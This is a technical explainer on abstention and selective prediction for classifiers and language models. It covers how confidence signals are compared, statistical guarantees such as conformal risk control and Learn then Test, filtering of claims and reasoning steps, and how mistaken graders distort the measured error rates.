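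Temperature scaling is a partial exception. It divides a network's raw class scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. With two classes, this can't change how answers rank by confidence, but with three or more it can. Rabanser and Papernot expect such changes to be rare, but give an example with three classes. One input has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, their top-class probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first input seems safer. At a temperature of 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second does. Raising the temperature shifts probability from the top class to the others. The first input's top probability falls further because both of its other classes have room to gain, whereas the second input's second-place class was already almost level with the top one and can gain little.

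On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration for all three network designs but left the gap almost the same as with the ordinary top-class score. Two methods that can reorder answers more freely reduced the gap. Self-adaptive training, which revises uncertain labels while the network learns, reduced it slightly, and averaging the predictions of five networks reduced it more. Temperature scaling and averaging differed in the same way on Gemma 3.

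Reordering requires information that the original score lacks. Averaging adds the disagreement between networks, and a second network adds internal features. The class thresholds of Fumera and colleagues are a simple way to add the predicted class to the decision. In the example with history and law questions, recalibrating each topic separately would give signals of 0.05 and 0.30, so one threshold would be enough.

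### Two signals with the same AUROC

AUROC measures ranking, but it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, and a deployed rule operates at one point on the curve. Suppose that a model gives 80 right and 20 wrong answers, and that two signals rank them from safest to riskiest:

- Signal 1 puts 2 wrong answers first, then all 80 right ones, then the other 18 wrong ones.
- Signal 2 puts 72 right answers first, then all 20 wrong ones, then the last 8 right ones.

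There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Signal 1 orders 18 × 80 = 1,440 of them correctly, and signal 2 orders 20 × 72 = 1,440. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but they give very different results:

| Coverage | Selective error with signal 1 | Selective error with signal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 4% | 0% |
| 74% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 82% | 2.4% | 12.2% |
| 92% | 13% | 21.7% |

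With a 1% limit on selective error, signal 2 allows 72 answers and signal 1 allows none, because it ranks two wrong answers first. With a 5% limit, signal 1 is better, allowing 84 answers while signal 2 allows 75.

A designer who knows the required coverage or error limit should compare the signals there, because the two areas described earlier don't identify the better signal for every requirement either. The area under the marginal-error curve depends only on AUROC and the model's accuracy, so it is the same for both signals. The area under the risk–coverage curve is 0.11 for signal 1 and 0.04 for signal 2, which strongly favors signal 2, even though signal 1 has the lower error at every coverage from 75% to 99%.

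### Entropy signals at strict limits

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested this on four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered general trivia questions (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and medical exam questions (MedicalQA).

The main signal was semantic entropy. The system samples ten answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. The method assumes that wrong answers vary between samples, so it fails when the model repeats the same mistake. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers had an entropy of zero. A threshold can only accept or reject these together, as with the questions in band A, so the error rate within this group limits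 how low the selective error can go.

The researchers added a correctness probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before it answers. They trained it on labelled right and wrong answers. The probe gave different values to many questions that all had zero entropy. For Qwen3 on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.844 with semantic entropy alone, 0.888 with the probe alone and 0.910 with both.

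The effect of a strict limit was clearest for Ministral 8B on BioASQ. The model got about half of the questions right, so with a perfect signal it could answer 59% of them under a 15% limit on selective error. The entropy signals met this limit only at very low coverage. Adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered the selective error of the most confident answers and improved the average selective-classification gap from 0.132 to 0.114, although AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.791. These differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, but comparing the signals by AUROC alone would have ranked semantic entropy higher.

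Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps, but their full results are more mixed when it is added to semantic entropy, the strongest of their three entropy signals. Adding it reduced the average gap in 7 of the 12 pairings of a model with a dataset and increased it in the other 5. Averaged over error limits from 5% to 30%, it brought the selective error on new questions closer to the chosen limit in only 5 of the 12 pairings. For Qwen3 on TriviaQA, it improved the ranking, but the average distance from the limit rose from 4.5 to 7.7 points. Each threshold was set on only 150 questions and tested on another 150, so a few errors could shift the result. The probe helped more consistently with the entropy signal that needs the least compute, which uses the probability of a single answer.

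How a system computes semantic entropy also matters. Its average AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.826 in the study by Phillips and colleagues, but only 0.524 in Kotte's experiments, which used a partly different set of models. Kotte grouped answers only when their wording matched exactly. Phillips and colleagues used a language model to judge whether two answers implied each other, so different phrasings of the same answer didn't count as disagreement.

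On MedicalQA, the most accurate models answered only 23.3% of the questions correctly. With selective error limited to 5%, these models would have to abstain on at least 75.5% of them, even with a perfect error signal.

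## Choosing the threshold from data with a statistical guarantee

The calculations so far treated the error rates of the four bands as known. In practice, a designer has to estimate them from a calibration set, a batch of labelled cases held back to choose the threshold. The obvious method, picking the loosest threshold whose selective error on the calibration set is within the limit, can exceed that limit on new cases because it tends to select thresholds that passed by chance. Kotte reports in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that abstention rules without a statistical guarantee exceeded the error limit in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

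### Exchangeability

Conformal methods account for this luck by comparing a new case with the calibration cases. They assume exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, even though each card changes what is left and so they aren't independent. If 400 calibration cases and one new case are exchangeable, each of the 401 is equally likely to be the new one.

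The assumption fails if the questions change between calibration and use. It also fails if the designer tuned the error signal on the calibration cases, because the signal then fits them better than it fits new ones. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate sets of labelled cases to train the signal, choose the threshold and test the result. If the calibration labels are wrong, the guarantee applies to disagreement with the labels rather than to real errors.

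### Two promises

Guarantees for abstention usually take one of two forms. With a limit of 5%, they are:

- **Expected marginal error.** The chance that the system gives a wrong answer to the next case is at most 5%, averaged over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn.
- **Selective error with high probability.** With a probability of at least 90% over the draw of the calibration set, at most 5% of the accepted answers are wrong.

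The two guarantees differ in which error rate they limit and in how they account for an unlucky calibration set. If the signal is useless and the base error rate is 20%, a system could meet the first guarantee by answering a random quarter of the questions, because only about 5% of all questions would then get a wrong answer. No threshold could meet the second, because about 20% of the answers given would still be wrong.

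According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), COIN limits selective error with high probability, while the newer method LEC limits it in expectation and so can choose less conservative thresholds.

### Conformal risk control for marginal error

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for limiting an expected loss, provided that loosening the threshold never reduces the loss. Abstention meets this condition when the loss is 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, because loosening the threshold can change the loss from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0.

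With n calibration cases and a limit α, the method amounts to three steps:

1. Let j be the whole part of (n + 1)α.
2. List the wrong calibration answers from the lowest error signal to the highest.
3. Accept a new answer only if its signal is lower than that of the j-th answer on the list. If the list has fewer than j answers, accept everything.

The system therefore accepts at most j − 1 wrong calibration answers. For n = 400 and α = 0.05, (n + 1)α is 20.05, so j is 20 and the limit is 19 wrong answers.

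The guarantee comes from treating the new case and the 400 calibration cases as one group. The system can answer the new case wrongly only if that answer is among the 20 wrong answers with the lowest signals in the group. Each of the 401 cases is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance is at most 20/401, or 4.99%. The rule allows only 19 wrong calibration answers because the new case could be the 20th. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, j would be zero at a 5% limit, and the system could answer nothing.

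The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the signal. For smoothly varying losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), so the method uses nearly all of the permitted error.

In the four-band example, 400 calibration questions would contain about 15 wrong answers in bands A and B together and another 29 in C. The rule would usually accept A and B, giving 70% coverage. In about 13% of calibration sets, A and B would contain 20 or more wrong answers by chance, and the rule would accept only A. If the signal also ordered the questions randomly within each band, the rule could reach the full 5% allowed by also accepting about 33 of the 200 questions in C. The selective error would then be about 6.8%.

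The true error can vary a lot between calibration sets, which the average over them doesn't show. In this example, with a continuous signal, the true marginal error of the chosen threshold has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points across calibration sets and is above 5% for 47% of them. *Conformal Risk Control* reports similar variation in its experiments. In one, the method chose a threshold for marking polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

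A designer who wants 90% confidence that the true marginal error is at most 5% can allow at most 14 wrong answers in the 400 calibration cases, instead of 19. A threshold with a true marginal error of exactly 5% would let through 14 or fewer wrong answers only 9.9% of the time.

### Why selective error needs another method

Selective error can go up or down as the threshold loosens. One of the two signals with an AUROC of 0.90 had a selective error of 20% at 10% coverage and 2.4% at 82% coverage, because the two answers it ranked highest were wrong.

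*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) expresses the limit on selective error as a limit on an average loss. With a 5% limit, an accepted wrong answer has a loss of 1, an accepted right answer 0, and an abstention 0.05. The average loss is then at most 0.05 exactly when at most 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. Loosening the threshold enough to accept a case raises that case's loss from 0.05 to 1 if the answer is wrong and lowers it to 0 if the answer is right. A stricter threshold can therefore increase the average loss, and the counting argument fails.

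Angelopoulos and colleagues had shown that conformal risk control can exceed its limit by an arbitrary amount with such losses. Their general fix replaces each example's loss with its largest loss at any stricter threshold. That doesn't help here, because every correct answer would then have a loss of at least 0.05 and the method would never accept anything.

The 2026 paper keeps the guarantee in expectation but adds a term for instability. Let K be the largest number of places the cut-off moves in the ranking when someone removes one case from the data. For a limit α below one half, the average loss can exceed α by at most:

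2(1 − α) × (average of K) / (n + 1)

With 400 calibration cases, a 5% limit and an average K of 5, this term is 2.4 percentage points. It must be divided by coverage to convert it into selective error, a step missing from the paper's corollary. At 70% coverage it becomes 3.4 points, so the guaranteed limit is 8.4% rather than 5%. A designer can estimate K by resampling the calibration data, and K should be small when the signal ranks answers well.

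Another approach chooses from a fixed list of thresholds. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the possible excess grows only with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as the calibration set grows. Without further assumptions, no analysis can remove this excess for the usual selection rule.

### Testing thresholds one at a time

To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, the designer can run a hypothesis test on each threshold. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) starts by assuming that a threshold is unsafe, meaning that its true selective error is above the limit, and certifies it only if the calibration results would be improbable under that assumption.

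When answers are either right or wrong, the binomial distribution gives the exact probability of seeing so few errors at a given true error rate. Suppose a threshold accepts 105 calibration answers and 2 are wrong. If the true selective error were 5%, the chance of 2 or fewer errors would be 9.9%. The threshold therefore passes a test that allows at most a 10% chance of passing a threshold whose true selective error is 5% or higher.

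Testing many thresholds this way makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the 10% allowance by the number of thresholds. This keeps the guarantee valid but can make it much weaker. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) calibrated a filter for false statements about images on 400 examples, with up to 20,000 candidate thresholds. After correction for the number of candidates, passing the test at 10% guaranteed only that the error rate was at most 17%.

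Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search. Their procedure sorts the calibration cases by confidence and tests a threshold in the middle. It moves to a looser threshold after a pass and a stricter one after a failure, halving the remaining range each time. With 400 cases, the search takes nine steps, so each test gets a ninth of the 10% allowance. A threshold that accepts 2 wrong answers then needs at least 163 accepted answers in total to pass at a 5% limit, compared with 105 if only one threshold were tested.

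One experiment tested this on CIFAR-10 with about 5,000 calibration images and at most a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. With a 1% limit on selective error, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, it answered 96%.

Fixed-sequence testing, which *Learn then Test* uses, avoids dividing the allowance. Before looking at the calibration labels, the designer orders the thresholds, usually from strictest to loosest. The procedure tests each one with the full 10% allowance, stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

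No correction for multiple testing is necessary because the procedure can't accept any unsafe threshold without accepting the first unsafe one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 10%. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives the same argument. The argument holds even if selective error rises and falls along the sequence, although a temporary rise can stop the procedure before it reaches a looser threshold that would have been safe.

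In the four-band example with 400 calibration questions, band A would contain about 160 questions, about 3 of them answered wrongly. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of three or fewer errors would be 3.9%, so A passes. A and B together would have about 15 errors in 280 answers, or 5.4%, and would fail. The system would therefore accept only A, for 40% coverage. With the same data and 5% limit, the marginal error guarantee allowed 70% coverage.

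A sequence can also fail at its first test if the strictest threshold accepts too few answers. Even with no errors, a threshold needs 45 accepted answers to pass the binomial test at a 5% limit and 90% confidence. The designer can avoid this by starting at a threshold likely to accept more than 45 answers, or by dividing the allowance among several starting points.

A procedure with a 10% failure allowance can fail that often in practice. In a CIFAR-10 experiment that controlled two error rates at once, the most efficient procedure in *Learn then Test* exceeded a limit in 10% of the trials, the most its guarantee allowed.

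### Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting bounds

The exact binomial test applies only when every answer is entirely right or entirely wrong. Many tasks give partial credit, and Kotte compares three methods that work for any loss between 0 and 1. Each tests whether the true average loss of the accepted answers is below the limit. Let m be the number of accepted calibration answers, v the variance of their losses and δ the permitted chance of a false guarantee.

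The Hoeffding bound uses only the number of answers and their average loss:

upper bound = average loss + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

For δ = 0.1 and an observed error of 2%, the square root has to be at most 0.03 to certify a 5% limit, which takes 1,665 accepted answers. Band A contains 40% of the questions, so the designer would have to label about 4,160 questions to get that many.

The Bernstein bound also uses the variance, which is small when nearly all the answers are right:

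upper bound = average loss + √(2v ln(2/δ) / m) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1))

At an error rate of 2%, the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and about 486 accepted answers are enough.

The betting method imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the error rate is below the limit. After an answer with loss r, the gambler's money changes by this factor:

1 + stake × (α − r)

If the true error rate is at or above the limit, the game is fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10 units, so reaching 10 units certifies the limit with 90% confidence. With a 5% limit and a constant stake of 0.5, each right answer multiplies the money by 1.025 and each wrong one by 0.525. After 198 right answers and 4 wrong ones, the gambler has 10.1 units. Kotte's version varies the stake and has to succeed in 22 orderings of the same answers, so it can need more answers.

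| Method | Accepted answers needed to certify 5% after observing about 2% |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1,665 |
| Bernstein | 486 |
| Betting, constant stake of 0.5 | 202 |
| Exact binomial test | 105 |

When answers are either right or wrong, the binomial test is the best choice. A sample size of 105 is optimistic, though. If the true error rate is 2%, about 35% of calibration sets with 105 accepted answers would contain three or more errors and fail the test.

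Kotte tested the three general methods on 716 configurations, each a combination of a model, a dataset, an error signal and an error limit from 5% to 20%. Hoeffding certified a threshold in 51 configurations, Bernstein in 72 and betting in 80. Where all three certified a threshold, average abstention on the test data was 7.6% with Hoeffding, 6.9% with Bernstein and 6.2% with betting. Over five random splits of the data, test error exceeded the limit in only 1 of the 409 cases certified by betting, and in one case for each of the other two methods.

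Even the best method certified only 11% of the configurations, mainly because the models' base error rates were often far above the limit, which forces heavy abstention whatever the signal. The testing sequence may also have contributed, because it could start with as few as 20 accepted answers. At a 10% limit, the Hoeffding bound requires at least 150 accepted answers even if none is wrong, so some sequences may have failed before reaching a threshold that could pass.

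The order of the methods changed at looser limits. With a limit of 30%, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 configurations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. When many answers are wrong, the variance is close to its maximum of 0.25, so using it tightens the bound by almost nothing, and the last term of the Bernstein formula makes its bound worse than Hoeffding's. Betting has its largest advantage when labels are scarce. With only a tenth of the data for calibration, it certified 4.2% of the configurations, compared with 1.9% for Bernstein and 1.1% for Hoeffding.

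### Single cases, subgroups and weak signals

None of these guarantees makes a particular answer safe, because each limits only an average.

The overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate within a group. Suppose the system accepts bands A and B, with 38 errors in 700 answers, and 70 of these answers are about law. If 21 of the law answers are wrong, their error rate is 30%, while the rate for the other 630 is 2.7%. The overall selective error is still 5.4%. In the tests by Cheung and colleagues, harder problems and longer chains of reasoning tended to have error rates above the overall figure.

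A designer can calibrate a separate threshold for each group if the system can tell which group a new case belongs to, but each group needs enough labelled cases. With the exact binomial test, certifying an error rate of at most 5% on law questions would take 105 accepted law answers with at most 2 wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops guarantees of this kind for language models.

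Groups defined by the true answer are harder to handle, because the system doesn't know the true answer when it decides. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that declares everyone healthy has an overall error of 1% but misses every sick patient. *Classification with Abstention under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) therefore sets separate error limits for sick and healthy patients. The method finds a region for each label that contains nearly all the patients to whom that label applies. It abstains where the two regions overlap and tries to make the overlap as small as possible.

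A guarantee also can't make a poor signal useful. If a system can meet its error limit only by abstaining on every input, the guarantee holds but the system is useless.

### Withholding part of an answer

A long answer often contains both true and false statements, so rejecting the whole answer discards the true ones. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) had GPT-4 split its answers into separate claims. Their best signal was how many of five further answers to the same prompt contained a claim, with a higher count suggesting the claim was safer to keep. The system removes the claims that score below a threshold and combines the rest into a new answer.

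An error here is a filtered answer that still contains at least one false claim. The counting rule for marginal error applies. With 50 labelled answers and a limit of 20%, (n + 1)α is 10.2, so the threshold may leave false claims in at most 9 of the 50. This guarantees that a new filtered answer will be free of false claims with a probability of at least 80%, where an empty answer also counts as free of false claims.

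For short biographies, the method raised the share of fully correct answers from roughly 25% to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. The share rose by about 15 percentage points for questions people had typed into Google, with a quarter of the claims removed, and by about as much for mathematics problems, with a tenth removed. The researchers labelled only 50 answers per dataset. Across repeated splits into equal calibration and test halves, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

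Claims in an argument depend on one another, which makes filtering riskier. One GPT-4 answer listed three powers of the imaginary unit i and added them up, but the second power was wrong. The filter removed the second power and the total, leaving true statements that no longer solved the problem. A filter might also keep a conclusion but remove the step that supports it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this with a graph of which claims depend on which. The guarantee then covers both whether the remaining claims are true and whether they form a coherent argument. According to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), the method assumes that the true dependencies are available, which they may not be in practice.

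A system can also sample several complete answers instead of editing one. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) calibrates one rule for when to stop sampling and another for discarding poor candidates. It guarantees that the remaining set contains at least one acceptable answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, but the user has to work out which one is acceptable. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) returns a single answer. Its method multiplies the confidence scores of all the claims in each sampled answer and chooses among the answers whose product is above a calibrated threshold. It can also abstain. The method limits the expected error, and the paper reports more useful answers than claim filtering gives, especially when the claims depend heavily on one another.

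For step-by-step reasoning, a simpler option is the method of Cheung and colleagues, which gives each step an error signal and keeps only the steps before the first one whose signal is above the threshold. For calibration, a problem counts as an error if the kept steps include a wrong one. Loosening the threshold can only add to the kept steps, so the counting rule works here too. With a 5% limit, the chance that the kept steps for a new problem include a labelled error is at most 5%.

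In one of their examples, a model had to calculate the chance of drawing a water card from a collection of Pokémon cards. The first two steps were right and had signals below 0.01. In the third step, the model forgot to subtract eight lost cards from the total, and the signal was 0.473. That exceeded the threshold of 0.156, so the system kept only the first two steps. A filter that judged each step separately would have kept the wrong final answer, which had a signal of 0.000, presumably because it followed correctly from the steps just before it.

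At a 5% limit, the method kept 97.2% of the steps in a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 95.8% for a rule that accepted or rejected each whole chain of reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it kept 81.6% compared with 77.9%, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. The signals that best separated right steps from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, didn't always keep the most text, because a single false alarm early in the reasoning removes everything after it.

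The researchers also gave the retained steps to four language models, which tried to finish the problems. In five of the eight model-dataset pairings, this produced more correct answers than providing no reasoning, all of it, or only chains that had passed as a whole. The largest gain was on arithmetic, where DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B went from 78.8% to 85.0%. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse on both datasets. The 5% limit covers only the retained steps, so a model that continues from them can still reach a wrong answer.

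## When the labels of right and wrong are themselves unreliable

The labels in a calibration set come from a grader, which may be a person, a program that compares the answer with a reference, or another language model. The guarantee covers only the errors that this grader would mark, and graders also make mistakes.

Suppose a grader passes half of the wrong answers and fails no right ones. If it fails 10% of the answers, 20% are wrong. In the four-band example, a rule with a 5% limit on marginal error would then accept A, B and about 172 of the 200 questions in C, because the grader would fail only 50 of all the accepted answers. About 100 of them would be wrong, so the true marginal error would be 10%. With correct labels, the rule would have accepted only about 33 questions from C.

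### Graders that also fail right answers

Let m be the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, f the share of right answers that it fails, and e the true selective error. The selective error according to the grader is:

reported error = (1 − m) × e + f × (1 − e)

For the four bands, three different graders would report:

| Bands accepted | True selective error | m = 50%, f = 0 | m = 0, f = 5% | m = 50%, f = 5% |
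|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| A and B | 5.4% | 2.7% | 10.2% | 7.4% |
| A to C | 12.2% | 6.1% | 16.6% | 10.5% |
| All | 20% | 10% | 24% | 14% |

If a grader fails 5% of right answers, a 5% limit on selective error is unreachable here, because even band A appears to have an error rate of 6.9%. When a grader also passes some wrong answers, the two kinds of mistake partly cancel. The last grader overstates the error rate when the true rate is below f / (m + f), or 9.1%, and understates it when the true rate is above that.

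A designer who knows both rates can solve the formula for e:

e = (reported error − f) / (1 − m − f)

This works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the accepted answers as on the answers used to measure m and f.

### How often language models misgrade

Some language models are much too strict when they grade answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model passed only 0.46% of the wrong answers but failed 8.5% of the right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. If the wrongly failed answers were spread evenly, no threshold could bring the measured selective error below 8.5%. The comparison also left out answers that the model failed at first and passed on a second look, so a single verdict would probably fail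 more right answers.

Some automated graders miss many errors. In *Calibration Is Not Verification*, Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026) calibrated a filter that removes doubtful claims from biographies, using GPT-4o's verdicts as labels. When they compared a second grader, GPT-5.1, with people on 200 claims, GPT-5.1 passed 9 of the 28 that people judged unsupported. They conclude that the filtered biographies may be less accurate than reported.

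A model can also reject claims that people find supported. GPT-5.1 disagreed with people on 30 claims in total, so it must also have rejected 21 of the 172 supported ones. Overall it rejected 20% of the claims, while people rejected 14%. These rates may not apply to GPT-4o, which supplied the calibration labels. But in a more direct check, people found support for 83% of 198 claims that the filter had kept, close to the 82% to 87% that GPT-4o's labels gave.

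The grader's instructions also matter. In *PRISM* (2026), a language model grader checked descriptions of another model's instructions for invented details. Its agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.441 to 0.705 after the researchers revised its prompt. Clarifying the written rules for human annotators had also raised their agreement with one another, from 0.532 to 0.746.

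### Random mistakes and conformal guarantees

Most of the theory on label errors concerns conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. In *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) tested the method on photographs that about 50 people had each labelled. They calibrated it on one person's labels, which differed from the majority's about 5% of the time. With a target of 90%, the sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time. The random mistakes made the model look less reliable than it was, so the method produced larger sets.

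If a grader reverses 5% of its verdicts at random, an abstention rule with a true selective error of e has a reported selective error of e + 0.05 × (1 − 2e). The reported error is higher than e whenever fewer than half of the accepted answers are wrong. The rule then abstains more than it needs to, but its true error stays within the guaranteed limit.

A lenient grader is different because it makes mistakes in one direction, turning the rarer label ("wrong") into the more common one ("right"). *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, simulated such mistakes by relabelling the rarest classes as the most frequent one. The prediction sets then contained the right label less often than with clean calibration data. The paper notes that this can happen in medicine, where annotators may mark a rare abnormal case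 as normal.

*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2023) derives a general expression for how label errors affect coverage and shows that they can raise or lower it. It also corrects for this effect, as does *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025), which recovers the threshold that clean labels would give if the noise level is known. Both corrections assume that labeling mistakes depend only on the true label and not on the input. For a grader, that would mean a subtle error is as easy to catch as an obvious one, which is rarely true.

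### Two automatic graders and two experts

The most detailed measurement of this problem for abstention comes from text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query. The usual grader runs the model's query and a reference query on one database and passes the answer if the results match. But two queries with different meanings can return the same result by coincidence. A stricter grader runs both queries on a set of databases and passes the answer only if the results match on every one.

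*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two graders on 508 questions about 19 types of database, with a suite of 24 to 59 extra databases for each type. Of 688 pairs of reference queries that belonged to different questions but gave identical results on the usual database, only 3 still matched on the whole suite.

The researchers then tested four models trained to write SQL. Each model wrote 50 queries per question, and the system grouped the queries that returned the same result. It answered with a query from the largest group and used that group's share of the 50 as its confidence score. The researchers calibrated the threshold on half of the questions using conformal risk control, limiting marginal error to 10%, and tested it on the other half. They repeated this for 200 random splits and three sampling runs.

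Two SQL experts later judged 1,028 distinct answers from two of the models, all from one sampling run, without seeing the reference queries or either grader's verdict. They agreed on whether an answer was wrong 97.9% of the time. The table gives the marginal error on the test questions for thresholds calibrated with the single database:

| Model | Single database | Suite | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
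| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| Kwai-14B | 10.0% | 18.1% | not judged |
| Omni-32B | 9.5% | 19.0% | not judged |
| XiYan-32B | 9.8% | 13.0% | 20.0% |

Switching to the suite raised the error by 3.1 to 10.2 points. In a second test, which used different types of database for calibration and testing, the smallest increase was 2.73 points. The error couldn't have fallen, because every answer that fails on the single database also fails on the suite, so the informative result is the size of the increase.

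Changing the confidence score didn't solve the problem. The error rate was higher under the suite with all six scores the researchers tried, including two based only on the probabilities that the model gave its own queries. Using the suite for both grouping and calibration brought the error rate under the suite back to about 10%, but the share of questions the system answered fell by 14 to 17 percentage points with three of the models and by 5 points with XiYan-32B.

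The suite also mislabels many answers. An AI reviewer examined 521 answers that had passed on the single database but failed on the suite, and classified only 26% as real errors. It attributed most of the others to ambiguous questions, faulty reference queries or unrealistic test data. For example, one reference query was meant to find students who have both a cat and a dog, but it matched them by first name only, so it would count a cat owner and a dog owner with the same first name as one student. This made no difference on the single database, but some databases in the suite contained such students. On those databases, the reference query and the model's query returned different results, so the suite marked the model's answer wrong.

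The experts also found errors that the suite had missed. They judged 15.1% of the answers it passed to be wrong for Kwai-32B and 17.7% for XiYan-32B. Among the answers it failed, only about 36% and 37% were wrong. The suite passed about 74% of Kwai-32B's answers and 86% of XiYan-32B's, so these figures imply roughly the following shares of all questions:

| Model | Wrong answers that passed | Failed answers that experts did not call wrong |
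|---|---|---|
| Kwai-32B | 11% | 17% |
| XiYan-32B | 15% | 9% |

This explains why the suite overstated the error for Kwai-32B and understated it for XiYan-32B, so a stricter grader is not necessarily a safe substitute for an accurate one. The expert results cover only two models on one benchmark, and the experts couldn't settle every ambiguous question. But the researchers tried nine ways of handling the unsettled and disputed cases, and in all of them the expert-judged error was at least 6 points higher than the error measured with the single database.

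### When the signal and the grader make the same mistakes

The text-to-SQL system uses the same database to help compute the confidence score and to grade the answers. A wrong query that happens to return the expected result is grouped with the correct queries. This makes the group larger, which raises the confidence score, and the wrong query is then graded as correct.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect by computing each of four such scores twice, once with the single database and once with the suite. For all four models, each score had a higher AUROC under the grader used to compute it than under the other. For Kwai-32B, the score based on the single database had an AUROC of 0.846 with that database's labels and 0.743 with the suite's. The score based on the suite had an AUROC of 0.804 with the single database's labels and 0.839 with the suite's.

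Compared with the expert labels, the suite's labels overstated the gain from computing the score with the suite. AUROC rose by 9.2 points for Kwai-32B and 8.3 for XiYan-32B under the suite's labels, but by 7.0 and 1.5 points under the expert labels. The 1.5-point gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that grader mistakes unrelated to the error signal pull the measured AUROC toward 0.5 but don't systematically favor any signal. They also prove that mistakes related to a signal can make that signal look better or worse than it is.

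Suppose a grader misses 38 of the 200 wrong answers in the four bands. If the missed answers are a random selection, the measured AUROC falls from 0.883 to about 0.865. If they are the 38 wrong answers in A and B, the measured AUROC rises to 0.957, and the reported error for A and B is zero, although the true selective error is 5.4%. The earlier correction formula can't correct this, because the grader misses 19% of wrong answers overall but all of those that the system accepts.

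In experiments by Santilli and colleagues, answer length affected both the error signals and the graders. Some signals assign higher uncertainty to long answers, and graders that count matching words often give those answers lower scores. Length alone was a competitive error signal with these graders, but it ranked last when language models did the grading. Language models agreed best with human verdicts on 450 answers, so the paper recommends them as graders, but it warns against using the same model for both the signal and the verdict.

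A grader and an error signal can share a bias even when they come from separate models. As a grader, GPT-5-mini tended to mark correct answers wrong when they were hedged. A signal that counts hedging words could flag many of the same answers as doubtful, and grading with GPT-5-mini would then make that signal look better than it is.

### Auditing the grader

Liu and colleagues recommend stating which grader was used for calibration and which for testing, and evaluating a signal with labels that it didn't help to produce. A designer also needs people to label a random sample of the graded answers without seeing the grader's verdicts or the error signal. The sample has to include answers that the system would accept, since these contain the errors that reach users. Corrections collected during use may cover only the cases that the system deferred.

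The audit can support a limit without assuming that the grader's mistakes are random:

true marginal error ≤ reported marginal error + share of all cases in which the system gives a wrong answer that the grader passes

If that last share is at most 2%, calibrating the reported error to 3% keeps the true error within 5%. For the text-to-SQL suite, the share could be as high as 11% or 15% if the system answered everything. In that case, even a reported error of zero would not show that the true error is within 10%.

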